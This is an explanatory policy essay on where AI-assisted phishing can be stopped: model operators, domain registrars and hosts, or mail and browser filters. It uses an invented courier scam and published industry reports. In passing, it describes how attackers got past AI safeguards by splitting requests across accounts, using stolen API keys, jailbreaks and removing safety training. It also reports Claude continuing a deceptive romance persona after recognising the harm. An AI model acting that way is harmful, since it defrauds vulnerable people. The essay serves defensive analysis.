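# Where to stop AI-enabled misuse: at the model, at the web host and domain registrar, or on the way to the victim

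## The steps of an AI-assisted phishing attack and who can interrupt each

In a phishing attack, a fraudster poses as a bank, an employer or a delivery firm to get people to hand over something of value, most often a password or card number typed into a fake web page. Security researchers call this most common form credential phishing. AI models that generate text and code can now write the message and build the page, both of which used to take some skill. The attacker also needs a web address, a server to host the page and a way to reach people, and depends on other companies for most of these.

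Three kinds of companies could therefore, in principle, interrupt the attack: those that run AI models, those that rent out web addresses and servers, and those that carry messages to people and open web pages for them. To compare them, we need to know which could prevent the same amount of theft with the smallest total burden, counting both the company's own spending and the harm to honest people, such as a shop whose site a host suspends by mistake. Theft that merely moves to another tool or provider does not count as prevented.

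This section uses an invented campaign to illustrate the steps. The attacker poses as a courier, here called Northline, and tells people by email and text message that a parcel is waiting and a small redelivery fee is due. Fake delivery notices were the most reported text scam in the United States in 2024, according to the FTC (2025), the federal consumer-protection agency. Many people told the agency they had paid a "redelivery fee" that was a trick to get their card number.

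### Writing the message and building the page

The attacker starts by asking a model to write the notice. If the model runs on its developer's own servers, as ChatGPT and Claude do, the developer can check the request before any answer goes out. The developer sees the prompt, the answer, and the account's sign-up address and earlier requests. The attacker's purpose is much harder to see, because a real courier's customer-service office would also ask for a polite notice that a parcel could not be delivered, with a link for rebooking.

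The model may decline to write the notice (a refusal), or a filter may block the answer before it reaches the user. In both cases the attacker gets nothing, and no victim has been contacted. The operator can also act later. Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs classifiers (programs that flag potentially harmful text) on what users type and on the model's responses, either before or after delivering them, and bans accounts that it catches. A ban after delivery does not take the text back, but the attacker loses an account and the ban may turn up a useful lead. In one case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

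The attacker next needs a working fake login page. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a page whose form displays in the victim's browser, whose server code runs when the victim submits the form, and which stores what the victim typed. The researchers had 14 models imitate four well-known login pages and then ran the code, whereas earlier studies had only inspected generated code. Of the outputs that got past the models' safeguards, 96.2% displayed properly, but only 38.7% of the displayed pages stored a password. The most common fault was that the page seemed to work but saved nothing. The researchers did not let anyone repair the code by hand, so the 38.7% figure describes an attacker who cannot program, and one who can would do better. The standard prompts asked for a site that looks like the brand's without using the word "phishing", and a web designer might make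 the same request.

An attacker can avoid the model's operator by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. The developer then receives no prompts and has no account to ban, and people have already modified some of these models so that they no longer refuse requests. The attacker can also do without a model by using a phishing kit, a ready-made package of files that sets up a fake site. In Ji and colleagues' test, 57.8% of 64 real kits aimed at the same four brands worked.

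How much an operator can see depends on how the attacker uses the model. A single request for a parcel notice reveals almost nothing. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which the company connects with Russian espionage, that built AI-driven workflows to research and register domains, configure email servers, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. An operator that receives all of those requests sees a sequence that no courier would produce. However, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, in which case each operator sees only some of the requests.

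### Getting an address and a server

The fake Northline page now needs an address, and there are three common ways to get one.

The attacker can buy a domain name from a registrar, a company that sells names under endings such as .com, each of which is run by a registry. At the moment of sale the registrar sees the name, the customer's contact details (true or false), the payment, and how many other names the same customer is buying, but there is usually no page to inspect yet. The name itself can be a clue, since few honest customers have a reason to buy one that joins a courier's brand to the word "redelivery". Buying many names in quick succession can be another. *Phishing Terminology*, from Interisle's Cybercrime Information Center, defines a bulk purchase as ten or more names on blocklists (lists of known bad addresses) that were registered through one registrar with no more than ten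 minutes between one registration and the next. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) reports that 37% of phishing domains were registered in bulk. The Center identifies these purchases afterwards, from names already on blocklists, but a registrar could look for the same pattern during the purchases, before anyone has received a message. It can also suspend a name later, in response to a report, so that nobody can reach any page under it.

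A second option is a free site from a subdomain provider, a company that lets users put pages under its own domain name. The attacker gets an address that begins with "northline" and ends with the name of a respectable technology firm. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) explains that these sites attract attackers because many businesses implicitly trust anything under those well-known names, and the pages come with a valid security certificate. The provider controls the address and holds the files, so it can see both the sign-up and the page. Some providers also offer AI page builders (Strutt and Piscitello mention Vercel's v0), so one company may receive the prompt, store the result and control the address.

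Alternatively, the attacker can break into someone else's site, such as a bakery's, and put the fake page there. The registrar sees nothing suspicious, because the bakery bought its domain honestly years ago, and suspending the domain would take the bakery's site offline along with the fake page. The Cybercrime Information Center therefore separates "maliciously registered" domains, which criminals bought for the purpose, from "compromised" ones like the bakery's. For a compromised domain, investigators ask whoever administers the server to remove the page. Suspending a maliciously registered domain is less likely to hurt a bystander, and the DNS Abuse Institute's *Best Practice* advises contacting the registrar first.

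The host is the company whose server stores the page and sends it to visitors. It can see that there is a Northline payment form in the account of someone who is not Northline, which the registrar could only guess. The host can act before the first message goes out if it scans new files. If it waits for a complaint, the campaign is already running when it removes the page (a takedown), and the number of people this protects depends on how quickly victims reach the page.

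It can be hard to tell from outside which company hosts a phishing page. Cloudflare accounted for 34% of phishing sites in the breakdown by hosting provider in the *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), a quarterly count by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. But the Cloudflare service involved is a proxy, which passes traffic between the visitor and the server, so the company an investigator finds first may not hold the files. Attackers can also do without a hosted page. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that some email attachments load a fake sign-in screen directly on the recipient's device, which leaves no page for a host to find. The stolen password still has to travel to a computer the attacker can reach.

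### Sending, delivery and the click

Once the page is in place, the attacker sends the notices. Bulk email usually goes through a sending service, which can see the text, the list of recipients and the rate of sending. Microsoft describes a fraud campaign of June 1, 2026 that reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours, through Amazon's email service. The messages passed the two standard checks on a sender, which confirm that the sending server has the domain's permission and that the message carries the domain's digital signature. Neither check tests whether the sender is honest, and an attacker who owns a domain can set up both. The campaign's speed matters more here, because a company that acts only on complaints would have had less than three hours to receive one, read it and respond before the last message went out.

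The recipient's mail provider comes next. It sees the sender's address and history, the wording, the links and attachments, and often the same message arriving in thousands of other inboxes at once, which the model's operator never sees. It can also follow the link and inspect the page, though some attackers put a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, in front of the fake page to block automated scanners. The provider can block the message just before it reaches the inbox or remove it afterwards.

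Email is only one distribution channel, or way for an attack to reach a person. If the Northline notice goes out as a text, the phone carrier takes the mail provider's place, and people in the United States can help it by forwarding suspicious texts to 7726. Crane Authentication, a security firm that contributes to APWG's report, saw phishing by text message rise 40% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Attackers can also use chat, and Microsoft acknowledges that messages in Teams typically bypass the filters companies place in front of their email. Attackers also buy advertisements, which the platform selling the space can review before anyone sees them.

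Then someone who is expecting a parcel taps the link. Before opening the page, the browser can check the full address against a blocklist and show a warning if it finds a match. This is the last control before the fake page, and it works only if someone has already found and listed the address, or if the browser can assess an unlisted page itself.

Once the victim has typed in the card number, the attacker has the data, but the money may still be in the account. The bank that issued the card sees the amount and merchant of a charge and can decline it or ask the cardholder to confirm it. If Northline had asked for an email password instead, the real email service would see a login from an unfamiliar device and could demand a second proof of identity. Neither the bank nor the email service can recover the stolen data, which the attacker may try elsewhere or sell.

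### How much phishing there is

The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) lists 1,450,117 reported phishing attacks for May to July 2026. That is 41% more than in the previous three months, but about 7% more than in the same months of 2025, for which the Center's *Phishing Activity* (2025) gives about 1.35 million. Quarterly totals vary a good deal, and the Center's previous quarterly table lists 1,206,064 attacks for November to January.

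An "attack" in this count is one fake site aimed at one brand. The Center collects reports from several blocklists and merges those that point to the same site, for example when the hostname and target match and the dates are within seven days of each other. Merging reduced nearly 2.2 million reports to 1.45 million attacks. The Northline campaign, with its thousands of messages, might count as one attack.

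Those attacks involved 1,129,248 domain names, and the Center classes 914,576 of them, or 81%, as bought for the purpose, compared with about 64% from November to January. Over the same period, attacks on subdomain providers fell from 163,341 to 102,947, which is about 7% of the latest attack total. The split between bought and hacked domains depends partly on method. The Center counts a domain as bought if it landed on a blocklist within 90 days of registration, and it also looks for telltale names and signs of bulk purchase. Strutt and Piscitello treat domains that fail such tests as hacked. A domain with an innocuous name that a criminal buys and leaves idle for four months can therefore be counted as hacked, so the true share of bought domains may be higher.

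APWG counted 1,069,681 attacks for April to June 2026. Its total covers a different period from the Center's and uses different rules for merging. The two totals are not independent, because the Center uses APWG's data as one of its sources. Both depend on somebody reporting the site. APWG notes that mail systems sometimes classify forwarded phishing emails as harmful and stop users from sending them to it.

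A count of sites is also a poor measure of the number of messages. Microsoft alone detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails from April to June. The count also leaves out fraud that needs no fake site. The June campaign that reached 67,000 people asked for a reply and contained no malicious link or attachment, so it would not appear in a count of phishing pages. Other online scams may now be a larger problem than phishing. Lagonsin (2026), in *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived*, reports that the internet company Akamai's scam detections doubled to 6.4 million and passed phishing for the first time in its data.

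Americans filed more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, according to the FTC (2026). That category is wider than phishing, and the reports cover only a small part of the fraud, since a study the FTC cites found that only 4.8% of people who experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. None of these figures shows how many attacks used an AI model to write the message or build the page.

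## The case for stopping misuse at the model

The company that runs the model gets the first chance to stop the Northline campaign, before the attacker has bought a domain or written to anyone. It has several ways to do this, which use very different amounts of evidence. It usually refuses a request based on a single conversation, but it can use months of conversations to decide on a ban.

### How the controls work

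*Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's guide for policymakers from the research organisation GovAI, describes how developers usually train a model to refuse requests, a method called fine-tuning. The developer further trains a model that can already write, using sample questions and answers, some of which show it declining irresponsible requests. People or another AI model can also score the model's answers, and the developer then trains it to give answers like those that scored well. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, which is less predictable than a fixed rule. Fine-tuned models refuse some harmless requests, and users have found ways to make them comply with harmful ones, known as "jailbreaks", such as presenting the request as part of a play script.

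Operators screen prompts and answers either with classifiers trained on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, or with a language model that judges them. Because a classifier sits outside the model, the operator can add one without retraining the model, as Anthropic recently did for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. Against phishing, checking the output has a clear advantage over checking the request, because the finished page has to show a bank's name above a password box however innocent the request sounds.

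The operator can also look at everything an account has done. Clifford explains that if a filter keeps blocking the same user, the company can flag the account as high-risk and then warn the user, reduce their access or ban them. Serious cases go to human investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says its team gets leads from detection tools, outside partners and public sources, then reviews the activity, tries to work out who is behind it and bans the accounts. The team uses what it learns to improve safeguards. Google says it combines similar measures for its Gemini models, using classifiers and protections inside the model and disabling malicious accounts.

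Reviewing accounts reduces users' privacy, since the company must keep conversations and sometimes read them. Clifford suggests that reports on broad patterns of misuse could spare staff from examining individuals' data. But some customers use services with "zero data retention", where nobody stores the conversations. Anthropic found a platform that used such a service to hide what its users were asking, which leaves investigators very little history to review.

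An investigation also turns up indicators, such as domain names and server addresses, that other companies can search for in their own records. An operator that shares them can help a rival, an app store or a mail provider.

For the most sensitive uses, the operator can check who the customer is before allowing access. Anthropic argues that the most advanced biological capabilities belong in programmes for trusted users, with checks on the account and the institution behind it, because a classifier cannot reliably tell whether a technical question comes from someone working on a vaccine or on a weapon. It is hard to see how this would work for phishing. Relatively few people need help with advanced virology, and most of them have an employer who can vouch for them, whereas almost every business writes to its customers.

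### What an early start is worth

An attacker can choose from many registrars and hosts, but only a few companies run the most capable closed models (which people can use only through the developer's servers). When one of these companies improves a safeguard, the change can reach everyone who uses the model. No single company could improve safeguards across email, text messages and advertising together.

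That matters because scammers use all of these channels. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operations that made first contact by text message, encrypted chat, social media post, paid advertisement or a combination of these. If a model declines to write the Northline notice, and the attacker has no other way to write it, there is no notice for the phone carrier, mail provider or advertising platform to block.

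The condition that the user has no other way is hard to meet. In one case of political manipulation, OpenAI was able to see what happened after a refusal, which is rare. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal. A single case cannot show how often this happens. Most fraudsters have fewer resources than a police force, but they also need much less help to write a fake parcel notice than the police would need to plan such a campaign.

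OpenAI also doubts that these operations succeed because of their text. Some AI-written social media posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and the company thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the text. It also thinks that whether a scam reaches and exploits its targets depends significantly on how it is distributed. Taking away the text may therefore leave the attacker with the more valuable part of the operation, its accounts and means of distribution.

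The evidence for early action is better, though most of it concerns influence operations, which use fake accounts and fake news sites to sway opinion. Anthropic points out that a social media company usually sees such an operation once the material is circulating, while a model's operator may see people planning the operation and writing the material. It says it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. One was a network of about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic removed the account, but most drew little visible response.

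"Early" here meant before many people were reading, though thousands of articles were already online. That is early enough for a fake newspaper, which needs time to win readers, but it would be far too late for a campaign like the one Microsoft saw in June, which took less than three hours. To prevent harm from such a fast campaign, the operator has to recognise the attacker during the preparations or refuse the request outright.

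The small number of operators is also less of an advantage because many people reach the models through someone else. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacker's tool mixed its requests with those of the keys' real owners, so an investigator looking at one account would have seen a legitimate business with some odd traffic.

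People can run open-weight models themselves, with no operator to block misuse. Clifford, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Someone who downloads a model can often disable its filters by changing a few lines of code.

### When to limit what a model will do

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, also for GovAI, offer a way to decide when controls this early are justified. They divide misuse into three stages. "Capabilities interventions" affect whether a malicious person gets the AI capability, "harm mitigation" limits the damage once someone is misusing it, and "harm response" covers punishment and remedies afterwards. Their example is fake pornography of real people. A developer can block its image generator from producing sexual images, a social media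 company can identify such images and stop people sharing them, and the courts can punish whoever made them.

In Northline's case, a model's refusal to write the notice is a capabilities intervention, a mail filter mitigates harm, and a prosecution responds to it. The same company may act at more than one stage, though. Banning an account that someone is using to prepare an attack limits capabilities, but Anderljung and Hazell count the loss of access as a response when it follows the misuse. Only the earlier ban protects the people on the current mailing list.

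Anderljung and Hazell advise developers and policymakers to prefer mitigation and response over controls at the earliest stage where possible, because of what they call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". The earlier a control acts, the less it can distinguish between good and bad uses. For example, a model that refuses to produce any text about violence will refuse a novelist as well as someone planning an assault.

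"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" argues that capabilities interventions are most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: the harm from misuse is especially significant, controls at the other stages are not enough on their own, and the developer can restrict access without affecting many legitimate users.

Severity is a weak argument for stopping phishing at the model. The total losses are large, but they are spread across many separate incidents, and the capabilities involved are writing polite letters and building web forms. It would be difficult to argue that the harm of letting a model do those things outweighs the benefit. How well the other controls work also matters, and that has to be measured. If mail providers and browsers stopped nearly every fake page before anyone opened it, refusals would add little, but even an unreliable control at the model could be worth having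 if they missed most of these pages.

The best argument for acting at the model is that restrictions there can be narrow. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a developer that monitors outputs, flags users who consistently produce inappropriate material and adjusts those users' access. If the classification is reliable, most customers never notice. This argument supports reviewing accounts much more than training a model to refuse anything that resembles a delivery notice.

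The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) defends model-level controls on more general grounds. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* replies to *AI safety is not a model property*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI Snake Oil. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill and careful consideration, and blanket statements that rule out either do not help.

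This modest claim seems right. It refutes the view that developers should never bother with refusals, but it does not show that refusals do much good against phishing. It also separates two kinds of work that a company like OpenAI does. Refusal training changes the model, and some of its effect remains when people download the weights, at least until somebody removes it. Classifiers, account reviews and bans are part of the service built around the model. Someone could think that no model will ever be safe in itself and still want its operator to investigate fraudsters.

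### Telling a fraudster from a courier

The most common objection to model-layer controls is that a model cannot distinguish a phishing email from a marketing one. This is often true for a single request like Northline's, because the fraud lies in who sends the notice and where the link leads, and the attacker can add the link later. Refusing all such requests would avoid helping thieves but would also deny help to legitimate couriers.

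An investigator who can read an account's other activity has much more evidence than a single request provides. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a dating service. Such an advertisement need not look criminal. But the same network had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final demand. In isolated cases, users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

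Some misuse is hard to recognise from the requests alone. Someone who wants one parcel notice and one web form never has to mention victims, and a careful attacker can spread the work out. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who worked through free accounts in 16 single-person organisations and broke the project into web-development requests that each looked harmless. The results included a fake antivirus login page that forwarded any passwords people typed into it. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well once the user split later work into smaller sessions.

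Reading one account's whole history would have helped only partly in that case, because the history was split across accounts. Anthropic first had to link the accounts using clues other than the wording of the requests. It eventually did so and banned them.

Sometimes the missing evidence is in the records of another company or department. SecurityBrief UK reports that an unidentified group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Google's investigators later observed phishing attempts against those accounts, aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector, and Google disabled assets connected with the activity. Looking up an email address is ordinary, but the phishing attempts made the purpose clear. Because Google also runs a large email service, it is better placed to make this connection than a company that only runs a model, though in this case the attempts had already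 begun when it did.

### Two fraud networks that lost their accounts

The largest fraud case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and users paid for coins to keep chatting. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time. The studio mixed in real workers, roughly one for every three AI personas, who could take video calls if a customer became suspicious.

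Refusals did almost nothing to stop the scheme. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude could not see the deception or the payments from any single exchange. In nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character. In a few, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but carried on. Only an investigation across many accounts exposed the scheme. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the other AI companies whose models the studio was using for images and suggested replies, and passed details of the apps to Apple and Google.

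At least 25,000 people had talked to the fake personas by then, so the action came well after the harm began. Anthropic does not say when the apps launched or how much their users lost.

OpenAI's case also became public late, on July 31, 2026, when the company published an account of a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, the group ran romance scams, fake investments and bogus police investigations. It used ChatGPT to invent personas, draft messages and keep records of its workers' debts and fines. Some conversations referred to people who had apparently been trafficked and were trying to escape.

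OpenAI found evidence of hundreds of victims losing thousands of dollars, but could not give a total. Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* quotes the company as dating the disruption to "earlier this year". OpenAI says its investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. WhatsApp had noticed this attack first, although in theory a messaging service sees an attack later than the model's operator does.

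Outsiders can check only parts of these accounts. Anthropic published some of the dating network's domains, server addresses and app names, which other researchers can look up, but the conversations remain private. For the romance scam in its February report, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed. Their messages suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI says it could not verify either figure, and scam workers reporting to a boss have reason to exaggerate. Another network in the same report, which posed as law firms that recover stolen money, is better corroborated because the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings about it. The warnings confirm that the scam existed, but not how much ChatGPT contributed to it.

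Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. Nobody can work out from such a selection what share of fraudsters the company catches, how long they usually last or how many honest customers it bans by mistake.

It is even harder to know what a ban achieves, since an AI company loses sight of people once they leave. One of Anthropic's biology cases gives some idea. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities and had changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

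## The case for stopping it at domain registration and hosting

An attacker who loses access to one AI model has other ways to make a fake page, but usually still needs a web address and a server. Domain registrars and web hosts can therefore stop attacks that no AI company sees.

Browsers use a directory called the domain name system (DNS) to find the server behind a domain name. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates this directory. It decides which generic endings exist, such as .com and .shop, and has contracts with their registries and registrars. Country endings such as .uk mostly fall outside those contracts, and so do web hosts.

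### What each company can do

A registrar can act before it sells the name. Interisle recommends that registrars check postal addresses with verification tools, screen out bogus customer details and vet anyone who wants to buy names in large numbers. It also recommends that they limit how many names a customer can buy in a short time and investigate suspicious orders before activating them. Before activating the Northline name, a registrar could ask why an unknown customer wants a courier's brand.

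After the sale, either the registrar or the registry can suspend the name, which stops the domain's email as well as its website. Rose and Aaron (2026) point out in *Submission of Interisle research report* that registrars can check the buyer's internet address, which outsiders cannot see. A registry usually cannot see the payment, but it can see every name under its ending, such as .com, whichever registrar sold it. The DNS Abuse Institute (2023) thinks the registrar should normally be the one to act, because it has the relationship with the customer.

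A domain name can also be deleted, but ARTICLE 19 (2026), an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, explains that this puts the name back on sale. Another fraudster could then buy Northline's.

The registrar and the registry cannot remove the page. The files stay on the server when the name is suspended, and the attacker can point a new name at them. The host can delete the page, or close the account and remove everything the attacker keeps there. The DNS Abuse Institute's *Compromised Sites and Malicious Registrations* therefore advises a registrar that finds a maliciously registered domain to suspend the name and notify the host. The registrar should also tell the customer, offer a way to dispute the decision and review the customer's other domains.

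*How working groups tackle DNS Abuse*, by the European registrar EuroDNS, notes that it is much easier to find out who sold a domain than who hosts the page, so registrars may receive complaints that a host could handle more precisely.

### What a suspension takes down

When the attacker bought the domain, even the loss of email is useful, because the attacker may be sending the notices from it.

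Suspending the bakery's hacked domain would cut off the bakery's own orders and email. ICANN's advisory *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* treats such collateral damage as particularly important when the owner of a legitimate domain does not know about the abuse. The host can avoid this damage by deleting only the fake page, but the page may come back unless the bakery also fixes whatever let the attacker in.

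Suspending a domain that many people share does far more damage, as happened with Telegram in July 2026. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* announced sanctions on First VPN Service, which the department accused of selling to ransomware groups. The department's list of the company's web addresses included one Telegram channel under t.me, the domain Telegram uses for short links to channels, groups and profiles. The .me registry suspended all of t.me. According to TechRadar's *US sanctions on rogue VPN accidentally break Telegram's short links worldwide*, this broke the links for about 19 hours on a service with roughly a billion users.

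A registry cannot switch off a single Telegram channel. Meduza's *U.S. Treasury sanctions on a VPN service knocked out Telegram’s short-link domain* (2026) cites the view that nobody could have blocked this one without Telegram's cooperation. Telegram did remove the channel, and the registry then restored t.me. The suspension broke millions of unrelated links and probably did not cut off the channel, because Telegram's other domain, telegram.me, kept working.

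That case concerned sanctions, and the registry may have had little choice. Murphy (2026), a journalist who covers the domain industry, thought the American company that controls changes to .me domains could not have resisted an order from its own government. But a registry would face the same technical limit with a phishing page on a free site, because suspending the subdomain provider's domain would take down every customer's site under that name.

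Only the subdomain provider can remove a single customer's page, and Strutt and Piscitello report that these companies struggle to find disguised scripts in time. ICANN has no contract with them as hosts, but they have to register their own domains. According to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which governments advise ICANN, the NetBeacon Institute has proposed that registrars and registries require subdomain providers to deal with abuse, as part of the terms they accept when they register a domain.

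### Why one report can expose many sites

In a study sent to ICANN's board in June 2026, Rose and Aaron argue that domain names are essential to every kind of cybercrime, since criminals use them to run fake sites, control infected computers and advertise scams. By their count, criminals bought at least a tenth of the names registered under generic endings in 2025. They bought many of these names in batches, so investigators who find one bad name can use it to find the rest of the batch.

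One batch in the study contained 442 names beginning with "teleg", followed by four random letters and the ending .pink. A single registrar had sold them all, and criminals used them to steal Telegram users' login details. Only 77 were on the blocklists that Rose and Aaron followed, and the two researchers found the others by looking for similar names. After several months, only 34 of the 442 had been taken out of service, although a registrar that confirmed one was malicious could have found the rest with a simple search.

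Rose and Aaron counted domain names as linked only if at least one was on a blocklist. The names also had to be registered through the same registrar or registrars, typically less than ten minutes apart, use the same hosting and follow the same distinctive pattern. They then checked every record by hand. Under .loan, .pink and .gift, they found 38% to 63% more names than the blocklists contained. All the additional names were still in the DNS in September 2025. The links are inferred, because outsiders cannot see who paid for the names, but registrars could check them against their customer records.

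A check of one customer's account would still miss part of a well-organised operation. Rose and Aaron describe purchases by FUNNULL, a criminal network that supplies infrastructure to scammers and that the United States sanctioned in May 2025. On one day in September 2024, it bought the numbered names from 00044.pink to 00099.pink through three registrars, so each registrar could see only some of them, while the registry could see them all. FUNNULL also bought names under endings that different companies run, so no single registry could see all its purchases.

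Bulk buying does not always show the buyer's intent. One customer registered at least 350,000 names under .bond in 2025, evidently for an advertising network. Others then used the network to spread software that steals information. A registrar that looked only for fake login pages might have found nothing wrong with the account.

Rose and Aaron also make an economic argument. Criminals rarely renew their domains, so a registrar earns little from each name, but they keep buying new ones. A registrar that turns them away has to pay for the checks and may lose honest customers who dislike the delay, while most of the harm from selling to them falls on victims. Economists call this a negative externality, and it gives governments a reason to intervene even when a registrar is making sensible business decisions.

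It is harder to establish how much registrars profit from these sales. Rose and Aaron reason that most criminals probably pay with real money, because registrars that kept losing money to stolen cards would have changed their practices, but they say this needs more study. Their sponsors included suppliers of blocklists and Meta, which has sued a registrar's subsidiary over its trademarks. Interisle says it worked independently of the sponsors.

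### What governments want ICANN to change

In June 2025 the governments at ICANN asked it to prepare new rules on bulk purchases and linked domains. Murphy gives an example of the current gap. If someone registers 100 domains for a spam campaign and a complaint names one, the registrar can meet its contractual duty by suspending that one. The governments want the registrar to investigate the other 99 as well. They also want the rules in place before ICANN adds more generic domain endings. A year later, a speaker in ICANN's *GAC Discussion on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026) described abuse as "still rampant".

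In the *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025), ICANN staff recommend starting with the duty to check linked domains. They then propose limiting new customers' use of application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software order domain names automatically. The staff cite NetBeacon's suggestion that these limits should depend on an account's history, such as its age and whether anyone has reported it for abuse. NetBeacon thinks this would be easier and more reliable than verifying the customer's identity.

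That seems a sensible way to spare most honest buyers, who need only one or two domains. A business that suddenly needs hundreds would have to wait or answer questions, and Murphy expects the rules to hinder AI agents that buy domains for their users. Patient criminals might get around the rules by letting their accounts age. Rose and Aaron report that some already leave domains unused for months because blocklist companies are more suspicious of new ones.

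None of these limits would catch a fraudster who buys just the one Northline name. To catch that purchase, the registrar would have to question the name itself or check the buyer's details immediately. Registrars currently have 15 days to verify contact information, far longer than a fast campaign lasts, and the governments want ICANN to reconsider that period.

### What registrars say they can judge

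Registrars accept some of this. EuroDNS's *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, by a co-chair of the registrars' working group on abuse, calls checks on linked domains a sensible idea. When a registrar has confirmed that a customer is using a name solely for abuse, briefly checking similar names in the same account takes little effort, and most registrars already do it. In ICANN's *DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP1 Working Group Session* (2026), a speaker described a tool for finding linked domains that was first used to help with customer support. The company later extended it to investigate criminals because that made business sense.

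EuroDNS objects to treating the timing of domain purchases as proof that they are connected. Some platforms send registrations in batches for technical reasons, so if a website builder submitted its orders once an hour, a bakery's registration could appear linked to a fraudster's. Rose and Aaron's method partly addresses this by also requiring a shared pattern in the names and the same hosting. But a person then has to examine the records, and the registrars mainly object to how much of that work they would have to do.

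Namecheap, one of the largest registrars, and its sister company Spaceship received 432,796 reports of phishing in 2025, according to figures that Murphy published. The companies confirmed 116,871 of them, or 27%. The other reports were not necessarily false, because the figures count support tickets, some of which may be duplicates. Staff have to assess each report before suspending anything, and the new rule would add a review of the customer's other domains to each confirmed case.

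Registrars also want to know when they have done enough. webhosting.today (2026) reports that the proposal relies on "reasonably available information" and does not define how thoroughly a registrar must investigate. EuroDNS fears that a registrar that finds no other abusive domains might have to prove that none exist, and wants the burden of proof to stay with the complainant or ICANN. The registrars' group, RrSG (2025), points out that its members will have to carry out any new rules and will answer to ICANN if they fail.

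The workload objection is weakest for large batches, because one review can deal with hundreds of names before anyone complains about them separately. EuroDNS itself calls suspending such names one at a time absurd. The objection is stronger for an account with a few unrelated domains, where a review may take time and find nothing.

Registrars' ability to judge a case also depends on the type of fraud. A copy of a bank's login page under a misspelled version of the bank's name is fairly easy to recognise, if the investigator can open it. In a business email scam, where someone poses as a company's boss and asks for a payment, there may be no page to inspect. The registrars' group says its members are not the best people to handle these cases but can act if they receive appropriate evidence.

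### The argument for restraint

In 2025 ARTICLE 19 interviewed 35 people from registries, registrars, industry associations and civil society groups. Many described suspending a domain as a last resort and wanted complaints to go first to the publisher or the host, who can remove particular material. The Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2026), a guide for lawyers, points out that people depend on domain names for email and other online services as well as websites.

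ICANN's own limits reflect this caution. Its bylaws prevent it from regulating what websites contain, and its definition of DNS abuse covers five mostly technical harms: phishing, malware, networks of infected computers, secretly redirecting people to fake sites, and spam that spreads any of these. ARTICLE 19 regards a narrow definition as imperfect protection but better than none, because it means registrars less often have to decide what people may publish.

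Going to the host first makes good sense for the bakery's hacked website, but much less for the domain that the Northline attacker bought, where a delay exposes more people and protects no honest publisher. ARTICLE 19 accepts that some domains should come down to protect users, but wants companies to consider whether suspension is proportionate even when the abuse fits ICANN's definition. Companies should be able to make that assessment quickly for a domain with no legitimate use.

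Its larger worry is that powers meant to fight fraud will spread. A 2017 European Union regulation let authorities order domain takedowns to enforce consumer protection law. The Union's 2023 rules on crypto-assets contain a similar power, which ARTICLE 19 says lawmakers copied without assessing the effect on human rights. Private companies want quick suspensions too. Lawfare links recent attempts to police content through domain names partly to pressure from the copyright industry. When the registrar group Newfold settled Meta's lawsuit in 2026, Meta gained a fast track for taking down domains it suspects of infringing its trademarks or of other abuse.

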